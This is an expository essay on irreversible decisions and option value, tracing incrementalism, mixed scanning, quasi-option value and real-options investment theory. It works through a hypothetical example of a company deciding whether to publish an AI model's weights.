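# Irreversibility and the value of keeping options open in decisions about AI

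## Why would it matter that a decision cannot be undone?

A decision is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would be too expensive or slow to be worthwhile. Flooding a valley behind a dam is a standard example. Engineers can drain the reservoir later, but that won't bring back the old forest and farms. Economists showed in 1974 that when people will know more later, ordinary cost-benefit analysis of such decisions leaves out the value of keeping the option open. Investment theory has a similar result, and some managers follow a rule of thumb that "one-way doors", decisions that are hard to reverse, deserve more care than others.

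The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence. When a company publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download, copy and run it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Some people conclude that developers and governments should make such choices slowly, or after a much wider review than everyday decisions get. The usual way of deciding is to take a small step, see what happens and adjust. That method has a serious defence, and whether these people are right depends partly on what is wrong with it.

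### The case for small steps

Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, made the defence in a 1959 essay, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". He argued against the ideal of comprehensive choice, in which a government states its objectives, surveys every alternative, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) compared that ideal with the United States federal budget. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more, and he doubted that any person or committee could master enough of it to make the comparisons needed for a full review. Splitting the work among subcommittees helps up to a point, but someone still has to coordinate them, and each develops its own goals. He thought some problems were so far beyond human capacities that flipping a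 coin would be more sensible than attempting a reasoned solution. Officials also disagree about objectives. One wants lower taxes for their own sake and another wants them as a means to full employment, but the two can vote for the same bill without settling the difference.

He called what officials do in practice the incremental method. Officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. They limit their analysis to the ways those options differ, and leave out consequences that they know to be important. They treat each choice as one in a series, and correct it later if it goes wrong.

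Lindblom defended even the habit of ignoring some consequences, using the example of a large highway programme. The president and some advisers want it for defence, for economic development and to relieve congestion. They ignore its effects on toll-road owners, road deaths, homes, recreation areas and churchgoing. In his account, other people will take up what the planners neglected. Toll-road authorities will do so while Congress considers the bill, and churchmen will do so years later, when they notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays. But a neglected value may move nobody to act for a decade. That delay is tolerable for churchgoing, since a later campaign can restore attendance. It is much less tolerable for homes and recreation areas, which may be gone by then.

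The 1959 essay also depends on later correction. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), Lindblom gave four reasons why small steps avoid "serious lasting mistakes". Policy-makers can judge a new step by the results of earlier, similar ones. They don't need to attempt big jumps that require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because they never expect one decision to settle a problem. Each step lets them test their earlier predictions. And they can often fix an error fairly quickly. If a step is permanent, experience of similar steps still helps, if there is any. But the step settles part of the problem, whatever the policy-makers expected. A test that exposes a mistake helps only with the next decision of the same kind, because they can no longer fix this one quickly.

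Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, lists the belief that policy-makers can remedy or reverse small decisions among the five basic assumptions of Lindblom's theory of incrementalism. The paper reports that this belief has been challenged by work on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder. Lindblom's own example of reversibility was a traffic engineer who relieves congestion with a series of one-way streets. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that even a decision of that size acquires passionate supporters, and anyone who wants to reverse it has to deal with them first. Lindblom also did not carefully distinguish remedying a decision from reversing it. A city might remedy a bad one-way scheme with a new crossing and never restore two-way traffic.

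Lindblom's 1979 reply to critics who thought his method too timid raises a harder problem. "Incremental changes add up", he wrote, and can bring about important change almost unnoticed. If so, each step adds to what would have to be undone. A series of steps that were each easy to reverse at the time can lead to a position that nobody can leave, without anyone having decided to go there.

A decision-maker who cannot rely on correcting mistakes afterwards is no better able to foresee them all, so irreversibility does not make comprehensive analysis workable. Jonathan Bendor's reassessment, *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, finds that Lindblom's critique of such analysis has stood up well since 1959, while the record of his positive case for small steps is more mixed. American weapons procurement may illustrate the critique. The blog Acquisition Talk complains that the Pentagon requires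 fixed requirements, lifetime costs and a detailed support plan before full development begins, as if the coming decades were knowable, and that approved programmes continue despite almost any bad news. It also judges that the United States would probably not have chosen the F-35 fighter in 2001 had it known how the programme would turn out, though this is only an opinion.

### Etzioni's reply

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a middle way between the two methods, which he called mixed scanning. He illustrated it with an imaginary weather service that uses satellites. Detailed pictures of the whole sky would be expensive and would give the forecasters more data than they could analyze. Watching only the regions where storms had formed recently would miss a storm that formed somewhere new. So the service should use two cameras, one that photographs the whole sky in low detail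 and one that takes close-ups of any area that looks odd in the first camera's pictures.

A fundamental decision sets the direction for many later ones, so decision-makers review a broader range of alternatives before making it, leaving out detail to keep the review feasible. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) describes a hierarchy in which incremental decisions prepare for fundamental ones or work out their details. The model also includes rules for dividing effort between the two levels and for changing that division when circumstances change. For example, a government might put nearly all its effort into incremental adjustments in calm times, but put much more into reviewing its overall direction in a crisis.

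The Truman Doctrine is one of Etzioni's examples. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for $400 million in aid to Greece and Turkey. By itself, the request was an item of foreign aid, but Truman tied it to a general policy of supporting governments under pressure from communist movements or the Soviet Union. For decades, American officials made their choices about aid, bases and alliances within that policy. This one large decision explains why the many small ones ran in the same direction. Someone who only counted decisions could miss this and conclude that American foreign policy proceeded by small steps, because most of the decisions were small.

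Military spending followed a similar course. In about a year at the start of the Korean War, the United States doubled the share of national product it spent on defence. Later budgets moved up and down around the new level. Someone who looked only at those later budgets would see only incremental decisions, although a different, larger kind of choice had set the level. Etzioni thinks a series of small choices amounts to drift when nobody makes the larger one.

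It is debatable how far this refutes Lindblom. He later made clear that he thought the two kinds of decision-making supported each other. *Assessing incrementalism* remarks that every real process is a mixture of the two, and if so, the theories differ little. It is still hard in practice to recognise a fundamental decision before making it. In 1947, for example, a member of Congress could have voted on the request for Greece and Turkey as if it were only a single appropriation.

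Etzioni's distinction also differs from the one between reversible and irreversible decisions. A later president could have abandoned the Truman Doctrine, and Congress could have cut the defence budget back to its old share, but both original decisions were fundamental because of what followed from them. An owner who knocks down an old barn cannot undo it, yet the decision sets no direction for anyone. Anyone who argues that an irreversible decision deserves the treatment of a fundamental one therefore needs to give reasons.

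### Expected value, discounting and learning

The reasons that economists offer use a few simple tools. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Suppose that a company is considering whether to publish the weights of a model. If the model proves harmless in strangers' hands, publication is worth 100 to society, in whatever unit one likes. If it proves useful to criminals, publication costs society 60. The company thinks the two cases equally likely. The expected value of publishing is then

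0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

In this example, publishing the weights has an expected value of 20 and keeping them private is worth 0, so a company that compares expected values and treats the choice as now or never should publish.

Discounting makes results that arrive at different times comparable. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a gain of *X* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 5 percent, a gain of 100 counts as about 95 if it arrives in one year and about 38 if it arrives in twenty. Delaying an irreversible choice makes its benefits arrive later, so they count for less. Discounting also gives less weight to lasting harms in the far future, so the decision can depend heavily on the rate a person picks.

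Being uncertain is a different condition from expecting to learn. Imagine two companies in the position just described, each giving even odds that its model is harmless. One has no prospect of finding out more. The other knows that outside testers will report in a year. A favourable report would raise the probability that the model is harmless to 80 percent, an unfavourable one would lower it to 20 percent, and the company thinks either report equally likely. Their expected values for publishing today are identical, at 20. The coming report does not even make the second company more hopeful, since the average of 80 and 20 is the 50 percent it started with. (If it expected the report to be good on balance, it ought to be more confident already.)

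The difference lies in what each can do next year. After a favourable report, the expected value of publishing at that date would be

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68,

and after an unfavourable one

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28.

If the company has already published, it must accept whichever of these outcomes occurs, and they average 20. If it has waited, it can publish in the first case and decline in the second. Uncertainty alone would not give it this opportunity; it must also learn more while it can still choose. Publishing today gives up that opportunity, and the calculation for publishing today leaves out the loss. Economists identified this omission in 1974.

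### The argument in five premises

In general form, the argument from irreversibility runs as follows.

1. Nobody can undo the choice, or can do so only at a cost or delay that defeats the purpose.
2. The effects of the choice are uncertain.
3. Information about those effects will arrive.
4. Someone will be able to act on the information when it comes.
5. The alternative to the choice keeps more options open.

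People often draw two conclusions from these premises without separating them. One is that the decision-maker should delay, and the other is that they should treat the choice as a fundamental decision and review the alternatives broadly before making it. The first is about when to decide and the second is about how, so a decision-maker can do either without the other. A company might wait a year for its testers and then decide in a ten-minute meeting, or it might spend a month on a thorough review and then publish. Even when all five premises hold, they give only a reason to delay, and the strength of that reason depends on how much the information is worth and what would be lost by waiting.

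Each of these premises can be false. Permanence is usually a matter of degree, and a decision that looks final may only be hard to reverse. If there is no uncertainty about the result, permanence is no objection. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and the people who carried it out had good reason to be confident in the result. The expected information may also never come, or may come only to those who go ahead. A firm, for example, may be unable to learn whether customers want a product until it starts selling it.

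The fourth premise concerns power more than knowledge. The testers may deliver a clear report to a company that a competitor has already overtaken, or to a regulator with no authority to act on it. The last premise can fail because doing nothing does not always leave more possibilities open than acting. A patient who puts off an operation can still refuse it later, but may lose the chance to have it while it would still work.

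## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry prove?

In 1974 economists in the United States and France found the same mistake in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a tract of wild land that its owner could develop now, later or never. They began with the economist Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and objected that they "treated a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic", giving a single figure where several were possible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris. The planners could run the road through public forests or keep them, and felling the forests would rule out much of what a later government might want to do there.

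Analysts often replace an uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that doing this leads to irreversible decisions more often than is best, even when the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average results and value 50 for certain the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. The case for avoiding irreversible decisions therefore rests on the chance to use later information, not on a dislike of risk.

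### The model

The economist Michael Hanemann later put the argument into simpler notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use in *Option Value*. Their model has two periods, the present and the future. Let *d*₁ be 1 if the owner develops the land in the first period and 0 if not, and let *d*₂ be the same for the second period. Development is permanent, so an owner who chooses *d*₁ = 1 has nothing left to decide. The benefit in the first period is *B*₁(*d*₁), which the owner knows. The benefit in the second period, discounted to the present, is *B*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂, θ), where θ stands for whatever the owner doesn't yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine. Both benefits include the value of any land that stays wild.

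The owner could develop only part of the tract, but the model assumes that benefits rise or fall in proportion to the area developed. If the first acre is worth developing, so is the last, and the best choice is always to develop the whole tract or none of it.

The model also assumes that information about θ arrives whether or not the owner develops. This assumption fits the medicinal plant example, since people would learn about the plant from research and not from bulldozing its habitat. If θ could be learned only through development, the proof would not apply.

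Suppose first that nobody learns anything about θ before the second period. The owner then has to make both choices on averages. Writing E for expected value, the best that the owner can expect from holding back or developing is

*V*∗(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

*V*∗(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)].

Now suppose that the owner will learn θ at the start of the second period. The two values become

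*V̂*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

*V̂*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)].

Developing at once has the same value with or without learning, because the land stays developed whatever the news. The value of holding back differs only in the order of "max" and "E". Without learning, the owner averages each option's value over the possible outcomes and then picks the better option, whereas with learning, the owner picks the better option for each possible outcome before the average is taken.

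The second order can never give a lower figure. For any value of θ, the larger of the two benefits is at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as the greater of the two averages. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. So *V̂*(0) ≥ *V*∗(0), while *V̂*(1) = *V*∗(1).

So the prospect of learning can raise the value of holding back, but it doesn't change the value of developing now. It can therefore switch an owner's best choice from developing at once to holding back, but never the other way. If no possible discovery would change the second-period choice, holding back is worth the same with or without the prospect of learning.

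Quasi-option value is the difference *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0), which is what an owner who has not yet developed gains from being able to learn before choosing.

### The release example

Consider again a company that could publish the weights of its model, this time with benefits in two periods. Publishing now brings society a sure 20 in the first period. In the second period, published weights bring a benefit of 60 if the model proves harmless, which has a probability of 0.8. If criminals find a serious use for it, which has a probability of 0.2, published weights cost society 200. Private weights bring 0 in either period. The average second-period result of having published is

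0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 200 = 8.

Publishing now is therefore worth 20 + 8 = 28.

If the company holds back and learns nothing, it reaches the second period with the same odds. It would then publish, since 8 is better than 0, and holding back would be worth 8 in total. If it holds back and finds out in time whether the model is harmless, it publishes only in the good case, and holding back is worth

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48.

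The quasi-option value is 48 − 8 = 40. Since 48 is more than 28, the company should hold back. A company that worked only with averages would compare 28 with 8 and publish.

Arrow and Fisher's concept corrects that error. Fisher and Hanemann's earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), describes it as a "shadow tax", an imaginary charge on the irreversible choice. If the company that ignores learning had to pay 40 to publish, it would compare 28 − 40 = −12 with 8 and hold back by a margin of 20, which is the true margin between 48 and 28.

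Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the value of information. Suppose that, before the company decides anything, someone offers to guarantee that it will know the truth by the second period. The best plan with the guarantee is worth 48. Without it, the best plan is to publish now, which is worth 28, so the guarantee is worth 20. The quasi-option value of 40 is larger because it is measured against a plan the company would not choose, which is to hold back and then decide without knowing the truth. Fisher and Hanemann show that, in general, quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information for the whole problem.

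If the first-period benefit is *b*, publishing now is worth *b* + 8 and holding back is worth 48. Publishing now is therefore better whenever *b* is more than 40.

| First-period benefit | Publish now | Hold back, then learn | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 48 | 40 | 40 | Hold back |
| 20 | 28 | 48 | 40 | 20 | Hold back |
| 40 | 48 | 48 | 40 | 0 | Equal |
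| 60 | 68 | 48 | 40 | 0 | Publish now |

With a first-period benefit of 60, the quasi-option value is still 40, yet the company should publish immediately. In 1984 the economist A. M. Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had calculated a different quantity, the net benefit of holding back, *V̂*(0) − *V̂*(1), which can be negative and is −20 in the last row. Arrow and Fisher had already written that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

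Fisher and Hanemann did accept Freeman's point that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit that an analyst can estimate and add to the total, as the pleasure of visiting a forest is. Comparing 48 with 28 already counts it, so adding 40 to the case for holding back would count it twice.

The threshold of 40 is the probability of the bad case multiplied by the loss it would cause, 0.2 × 200. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains why. The correction equals the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if that were possible. The benefit of 60 in the good case doesn't affect the threshold, because a company that waits still gets the second-period benefit and gives up only the first-period benefit. If the good-case benefit were 120, publishing now would be worth 76 and holding back 96, so the margin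 would still be 20. In this model, then, expecting larger eventual benefits from a technology is not a reason to publish sooner.

The threshold equals the quasi-option value only when publishing in the second period looks at least as good, on average, as not publishing. If the probability of the bad case rises to 0.3, the average second-period result of having published falls to −18. A company that held back and learned nothing would then keep the weights private, for a value of 0. One that learned the truth could expect 0.7 × 60 = 42, so the quasi-option value would be 42. But publishing now would be better than waiting only if the first-period benefit exceeded 0.3 × 200 = 60.

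### How large the effect can be

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) applied the method to a partly invented case. In 1977 a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and is immune to several major virus diseases. Clearing the area for farming would have destroyed it. Fisher and Hanemann supposed that preserving the habitat had a 25 percent chance of leading to cheaper corn, worth at most $6.82 billion, and that developing it had a 90 percent chance of some benefit, worth at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

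Development looked about four times better, but the quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore wait unless the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who used averages would have gone ahead for any immediate advantage. The dollar figures are only illustrative because they rest on assumed probabilities, but they show that the option to preserve can have value even when preservation is unlikely to turn out best.

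Albers, Fisher and Hanemann studied a more realistic case in 1996, Khao Yai National Park in central Thailand. Mäler and Fisher describe the results in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*. The study divided the area into four plots and considered three twelve-year periods. In each period a plot could stay preserved, go to an intermediate use such as shifting cultivation, or become permanent farmland and eucalyptus plantations. The last use was irreversible. The future value of preservation was uncertain. It would be high if the park kept a viable population of Asian elephants, and low if tourism declined.

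The researchers worked out the best plan twice, first using average benefits, then assuming that managers would learn the benefits of each use at the start of each period. The plans were the same for three of the plots, but the first called for developing one of the two inner plots and the second for preserving it. Developing that plot would have halved the local parkland.

The option value in this study was only 1.6 percent of the land's total value. An option value that small can change a decision only when the alternatives are close in value, as they evidently were for that plot. Mäler and Fisher suspect that the study understates option value, which grows when the uncertainty is about nearer periods and when the possible outcomes differ more. In the release example, the possible outcomes are 60 and −200, and the quasi-option value is larger than the value of publishing now.

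Mäler and Fisher add that most applied cost-benefit studies of environmental decisions still use averages. People may do better when they decide for themselves. Henry predicted that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had students make choices under uncertainty in a laboratory and found strong support for this prediction. In a companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), they concluded that the effect is also compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility. People may therefore keep options open without doing anything like the calculation above. But the students knew they would get more information, while a planner or a company often has to guess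 whether any will come.

### Choices of more or less

Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but many other irreversible choices are a matter of degree, such as how many acres to clear or how much carbon dioxide to emit. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann warns that some of the conclusions need modifying when the level of development can vary continuously.

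The central result still holds in a natural case. Graham-Tomasi drops the assumption that benefits are proportional to area and supposes that each extra acre is worth less than the one before. The benefits of a given amount of development follow the same pattern in both periods. An owner who ignores learning then picks the amount, *q*, that gives the best average result in the first period and keeps it in the second.

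For an owner who expects to learn, the best amount to develop at the start is never more than *q*. Having one more developed acre at the beginning of the second period can never help, because the owner could add it then if the news favoured development, and would otherwise be stuck with an acre that should have stayed wild. So an owner who planned to develop more than *q* could cut back to *q*, do better in the first period and do no worse in the second. The best amount is strictly less than *q* if there is some chance of news that would make the owner regret having developed that much.

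In this setting, quasi-option value and the shadow tax are different amounts. Quasi-option value is the total difference that learning makes to the value of a whole plan. The shadow tax, which would lead an owner who ignores learning to the right decision, is a charge per acre equal to the expected future loss from the last acre developed. The two are equal in the all-or-nothing model because there is only one unit to tax. Since they can differ, Graham-Tomasi proposed calling the charge a "quasi-option tax".

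### Epstein's condition

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a more general test that covers partial choices and imperfect information. The test depends on how learning changes the future value of having done a little more today.

Let *x*₁ be the amount chosen today and *x*₂ the amount chosen later, from whatever range *x*₁ still allows. Let *z* be the unknown fact, and let π be the decision-maker's beliefs about it when the time comes to choose *x*₂, with probability πᵢ on each possibility *z*ᵢ. The best future result that the decision-maker can expect is then

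*J*(*x*₁, π) = max Σ πᵢ *B*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*ᵢ),

where the maximum is over the permitted values of *x*₂. The slope of *J* with respect to *x*₁, written ∂*J*/∂*x*₁, is the future gain or loss from having done slightly more today.

Better information spreads out the beliefs the decision-maker may end up with. Someone who learns nothing keeps the starting probabilities, while someone who learns everything ends with a probability of 0 or 1. As with the outside testers' report, the possible later beliefs still average to the starting belief.

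A function is concave if spreading out its inputs around a fixed average can only lower its average value or leave it unchanged. It is convex if spreading them out can only raise the average or leave it unchanged. Epstein's theorem, for cases where *J* itself is concave in *x*₁, is that

- if ∂*J*/∂*x*₁ is concave in π, better information makes the best *x*₁ smaller or leaves it unchanged;
- if ∂*J*/∂*x*₁ is convex in π, better information makes the best *x*₁ larger or leaves it unchanged.

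The proof starts from the best *x*₁, where the gain today from doing slightly more equals the average future loss. If the slope is concave, better information lowers its average, so the future loss becomes larger than the gain. The decision-maker then has to cut *x*₁ to make the two equal again.

The release example shows the concave case. Let *p* be the company's probability that the model is harmless when the second period begins. If it has already published, it can expect 60*p* − 200(1 − *p*), which is 260*p* − 200. If it has held back, it can expect that amount or 0, whichever is larger. The future gain from having published is the difference,

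min{0, 260*p* − 200}.

This is never positive. It is 0 when *p* is above about 0.77, because the company would then publish anyway. Below that point it falls steadily, reaching −200 when *p* is 0. With no learning, *p* stays at 0.8, so having published early makes no difference in the second period. With complete learning, *p* ends at 1 with probability 0.8 and at 0 with probability 0.2, so the average is −40.

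An imperfect test has a smaller effect. Suppose the company expects a test that gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the model is harmless. A favourable result would raise *p* to about 0.97, and an unfavourable one, which has a probability of 0.26, would lower it to about 0.31. The average loss from having already published would then be 31.2, so holding back would be worth 8 + 31.2 = 39.2, which is still more than the 28 from publishing now.

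Mäler and Fisher use the theorem to settle two broad classes of case. For an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can reverse, the prospect of better information never turns a decision to hold back into a decision to act, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. For choices of degree, they assume that the total benefit is the sum of each period's benefits, and that today's choice affects later benefits only by limiting the later choice. The slope is then the smaller of zero and an average, as in the release example. It is concave, so here too, expecting to learn more means doing less that is irreversible.

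The result weakens if people can pay to undo the choice. Mäler and Fisher consider land that can be restored at a constant cost per acre. That cost limits the loss from having developed too much, since an owner who gets terrible news can pay to restore the land. The slope is then neither concave nor convex. Some kinds of information lead to less development today and others to more, so no general rule holds.

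### When learning argues for doing more

Today's choice can affect future welfare directly as well as limit later choices. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a substance, such as carbon dioxide or asbestos, that is useful now but may prove harmful later, with damage that depends on the total consumed. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects further scientific information about it, and ask which should consume less of the substance today.

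Expecting information has two opposing effects on how much a society consumes now. The society can adjust its later consumption to what it learns, so it has less need to make sacrifices now that may prove pointless. But it will also take larger exposures after good news and smaller ones after bad, which makes its future look riskier today, and a cautious society prepares for a riskier future by consuming less now.

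Which effect wins depends on how the society values consumption in the second period. Write *v* for that value. Economists measure aversion to risk by −*v*″/*v*′, where the primes stand for successive derivatives. They measure prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, by −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

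−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′).

For the most common family of functions, *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion exactly when γ is less than 1. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible. But economic models commonly set γ to 1 or more, and when γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect substance today.

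This does not contradict Arrow, Fisher and Henry. In their models, early development causes later harm only by closing off a choice. In Gollier and colleagues' model, early consumption causes harm by adding to a total, and would do so even if every later choice stayed open. Gollier and colleagues also allow for an irreversibility constraint, which in the climate case is that people cannot emit a negative amount of carbon dioxide. But they doubt that people will ever want to, and think the likelier problem is that high emissions today will force deep cuts later.

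In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) dispute the impression that the effect seldom holds outside the simplest models. They argue that several conditions in the literature, including that of Gollier and colleagues, are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even when a condition fails. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Gollier and colleagues ask when *any* improvement in information would lead to less consumption today. If their condition fails, some possible improvement may lead to more, but the particular information a decision-maker expects may still lead to less.

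Narain and colleagues also point out that doing less today doesn't always keep more options open. Suppose a firm has to buy its machines now but can hire workers later, once it knows the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm can buy few machines and still be free to produce a wide range of amounts. If they can't, it needs many machines to do so. Epstein had found that learning sometimes makes such a firm buy more machines, and he treated this as evidence against the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues reply that buying more machines keeps more options open in those cases, so the effect holds.

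They accept two kinds of exception. One is a numerical example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont with an oddly shaped benefit function, which they consider unlike an ordinary economic problem. The other, from Epstein, concerns a person who divides money among three periods and will learn in the second what return the remaining savings will earn. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open, but someone who strongly prefers to consume about the same amount in every period will save less when expecting this information. Someone who knows the return can divide the money better between the last two periods, and so needs to put less aside for them.

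In most models the same number, γ, sets both dislike of risk and preference for steady consumption, so it is hard to tell which one causes the exception. Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separated the two. Learning reduced first-period saving only when the preference for steady consumption was strong, and this could happen with either high or low risk aversion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a discussion paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. This is true in the release example, where learning the truth is worth 40 to a company that has held back and nothing to one that has published.

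Narain and colleagues regard the savings case as special because the effect holds when analysts simply add up an investment's benefits over time, as they usually do. That defence is reasonable for a single road or park, but less convincing for a risk to a whole society's consumption, where an equal gain in one period may not make up for a loss in another.

All of these models assume that the decision-maker knows whether a choice is permanent. Mäler and Fisher also consider a decision-maker who is unsure and assigns a probability to the choice being irreversible. The best amount to do today is then between the best amounts for a fully reversible choice and a fully irreversible one, and it falls as the probability of irreversibility rises. This holds even if no further information will arrive, because a permanent choice can also commit the decision-maker to an amount that suits the first period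 better than the second.

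## How much better must acting now be than waiting?

A firm deciding whether to build a factory is in a similar position to the owner of wild land. It can't get its money back if the factory does badly, but it can usually wait. In the 1980s economists began to work out how large a project's expected return should be before a firm commits to it, by treating the chance to invest as a financial option. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, without having to. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right to pay a fixed cost for something of uncertain value, and it uses up that right by building.

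Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings a net gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain in today's money is

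0.5 × (1,500 − 800/1.1) = 386.

The firm should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable. The $86 difference is the real option value, what the firm gains by being able to postpone the choice instead of having to make it now or never. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. Selling widgets in advance to protect against a fall in price would not make building now better than waiting, since building now would still be worth $300 on average.

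### The hurdle

In that example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project whose future value always remains uncertain. A firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time to receive a project worth *V*. The firm always knows the current *V*, but *V* keeps changing at random. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck built a general theory on this kind of reasoning, in which firms wait for better information but never have all of it.

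Suppose the firm picks a target, *T*, and invests when *V* first reaches it. A higher target brings a larger profit, *T* − *I*, but the firm will wait longer and may never get there. McDonald and Siegel showed that the plan is worth

(*T* − *I*) × (*V*/*T*)^β

today, where β is a number above 1 that determines how heavily the wait counts against the profit. For example, let *I* and *V* both be 100 and β be 2. A target of 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)² = 22. A target of 200 is worth 25, and a target of 300 is worth 22 again. The best target is always

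*V*∗ = β/(β − 1) × *I*,

which is 200 here. A project that would only break even today is thus worth 25 to a firm that can wait.

The value of β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0.

Here *r* is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which a firm gives up while it waits. The equation requires the chance to invest to grow in value at the interest rate, on average, until the firm uses it. (This assumes that investors are risk-neutral or can hedge the project's risk.)

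In Pindyck's standard case, the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent. The equation then reduces to β(β − 1) = 2 × 0.04/0.2² = 2, so β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility is 40 percent, β(β − 1) is 0.5, β is about 1.37, and the hurdle rises to about 3.7 times the cost. The same formula gives these hurdles for other cases with an interest rate of 4 percent:

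| Volatility | Hurdle if the payout rate is 4% | Hurdle if the payout rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × cost | 1.1 × cost |
| 20% | 2.0 × cost | 1.4 × cost |
| 30% | 2.8 × cost | 1.8 × cost |
| 40% | 3.7 × cost | 2.3 × cost |

Business schools usually teach that a company should invest as soon as a project is worth its cost. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20 or 30 percent conservative for many projects, so following that rule could be a large mistake. Volatility may also explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land that held oil while spending less on developing it. The price of oil had fallen, but it had also become harder to predict, which made the right to drill more valuable and drilling immediately less attractive.

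The payout rate matters as much as volatility. If waiting cost nothing, the firm would never invest, and if waiting were extremely expensive, the usual rule would be right. McDonald and Siegel also considered the chance that *V* suddenly drops to zero, for example because another company introduces a better product. That risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the standard case, a 4 percent yearly chance of such a drop lowers the hurdle from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost.

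The standard formula does not establish that an AI company should publish a model's weights only when the benefits are twice the costs. It requires an observable value whose volatility can be estimated. Widgets and oil have market prices, but the value of published weights to society does not. The formula also assumes that value changes gradually, while the harm from publishing might come as one large loss.

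### The bad news principle

According to a simpler rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that new information will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

In the widget example, if the price falls, a firm that builds now will have paid $800 for future sales worth $500. It loses $300 half of the time, an average of $150. Waiting avoids that loss and saves another $36 on average, because the firm pays for the factory a year later if the price rises. But waiting also gives up $100 of sales this year. The advantage of waiting is therefore $150 + $36 − $100 = $86, as before.

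The good price of $150 does not affect this sum. If it were $250, building now would be worth $800 and waiting $886, so the advantage of waiting would still be $86. But if the bad price were $25 instead of $50, the advantage would grow to $211. How good the good news might be makes no difference to whether a firm should invest now or wait, which economists call the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that the firm collects the profits that follow good news under either plan, so they cancel out. A government cap on a firm's highest profits therefore makes the investment worth less but does not change when the firm invests, provided that the cap applies only above the level of profit at which the firm would have invested anyway.

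Higher volatility makes very good and very bad results more likely, but only the bad ones give the firm a reason to wait. The release example works the same way, since its threshold of 40 depended only on the bad case.

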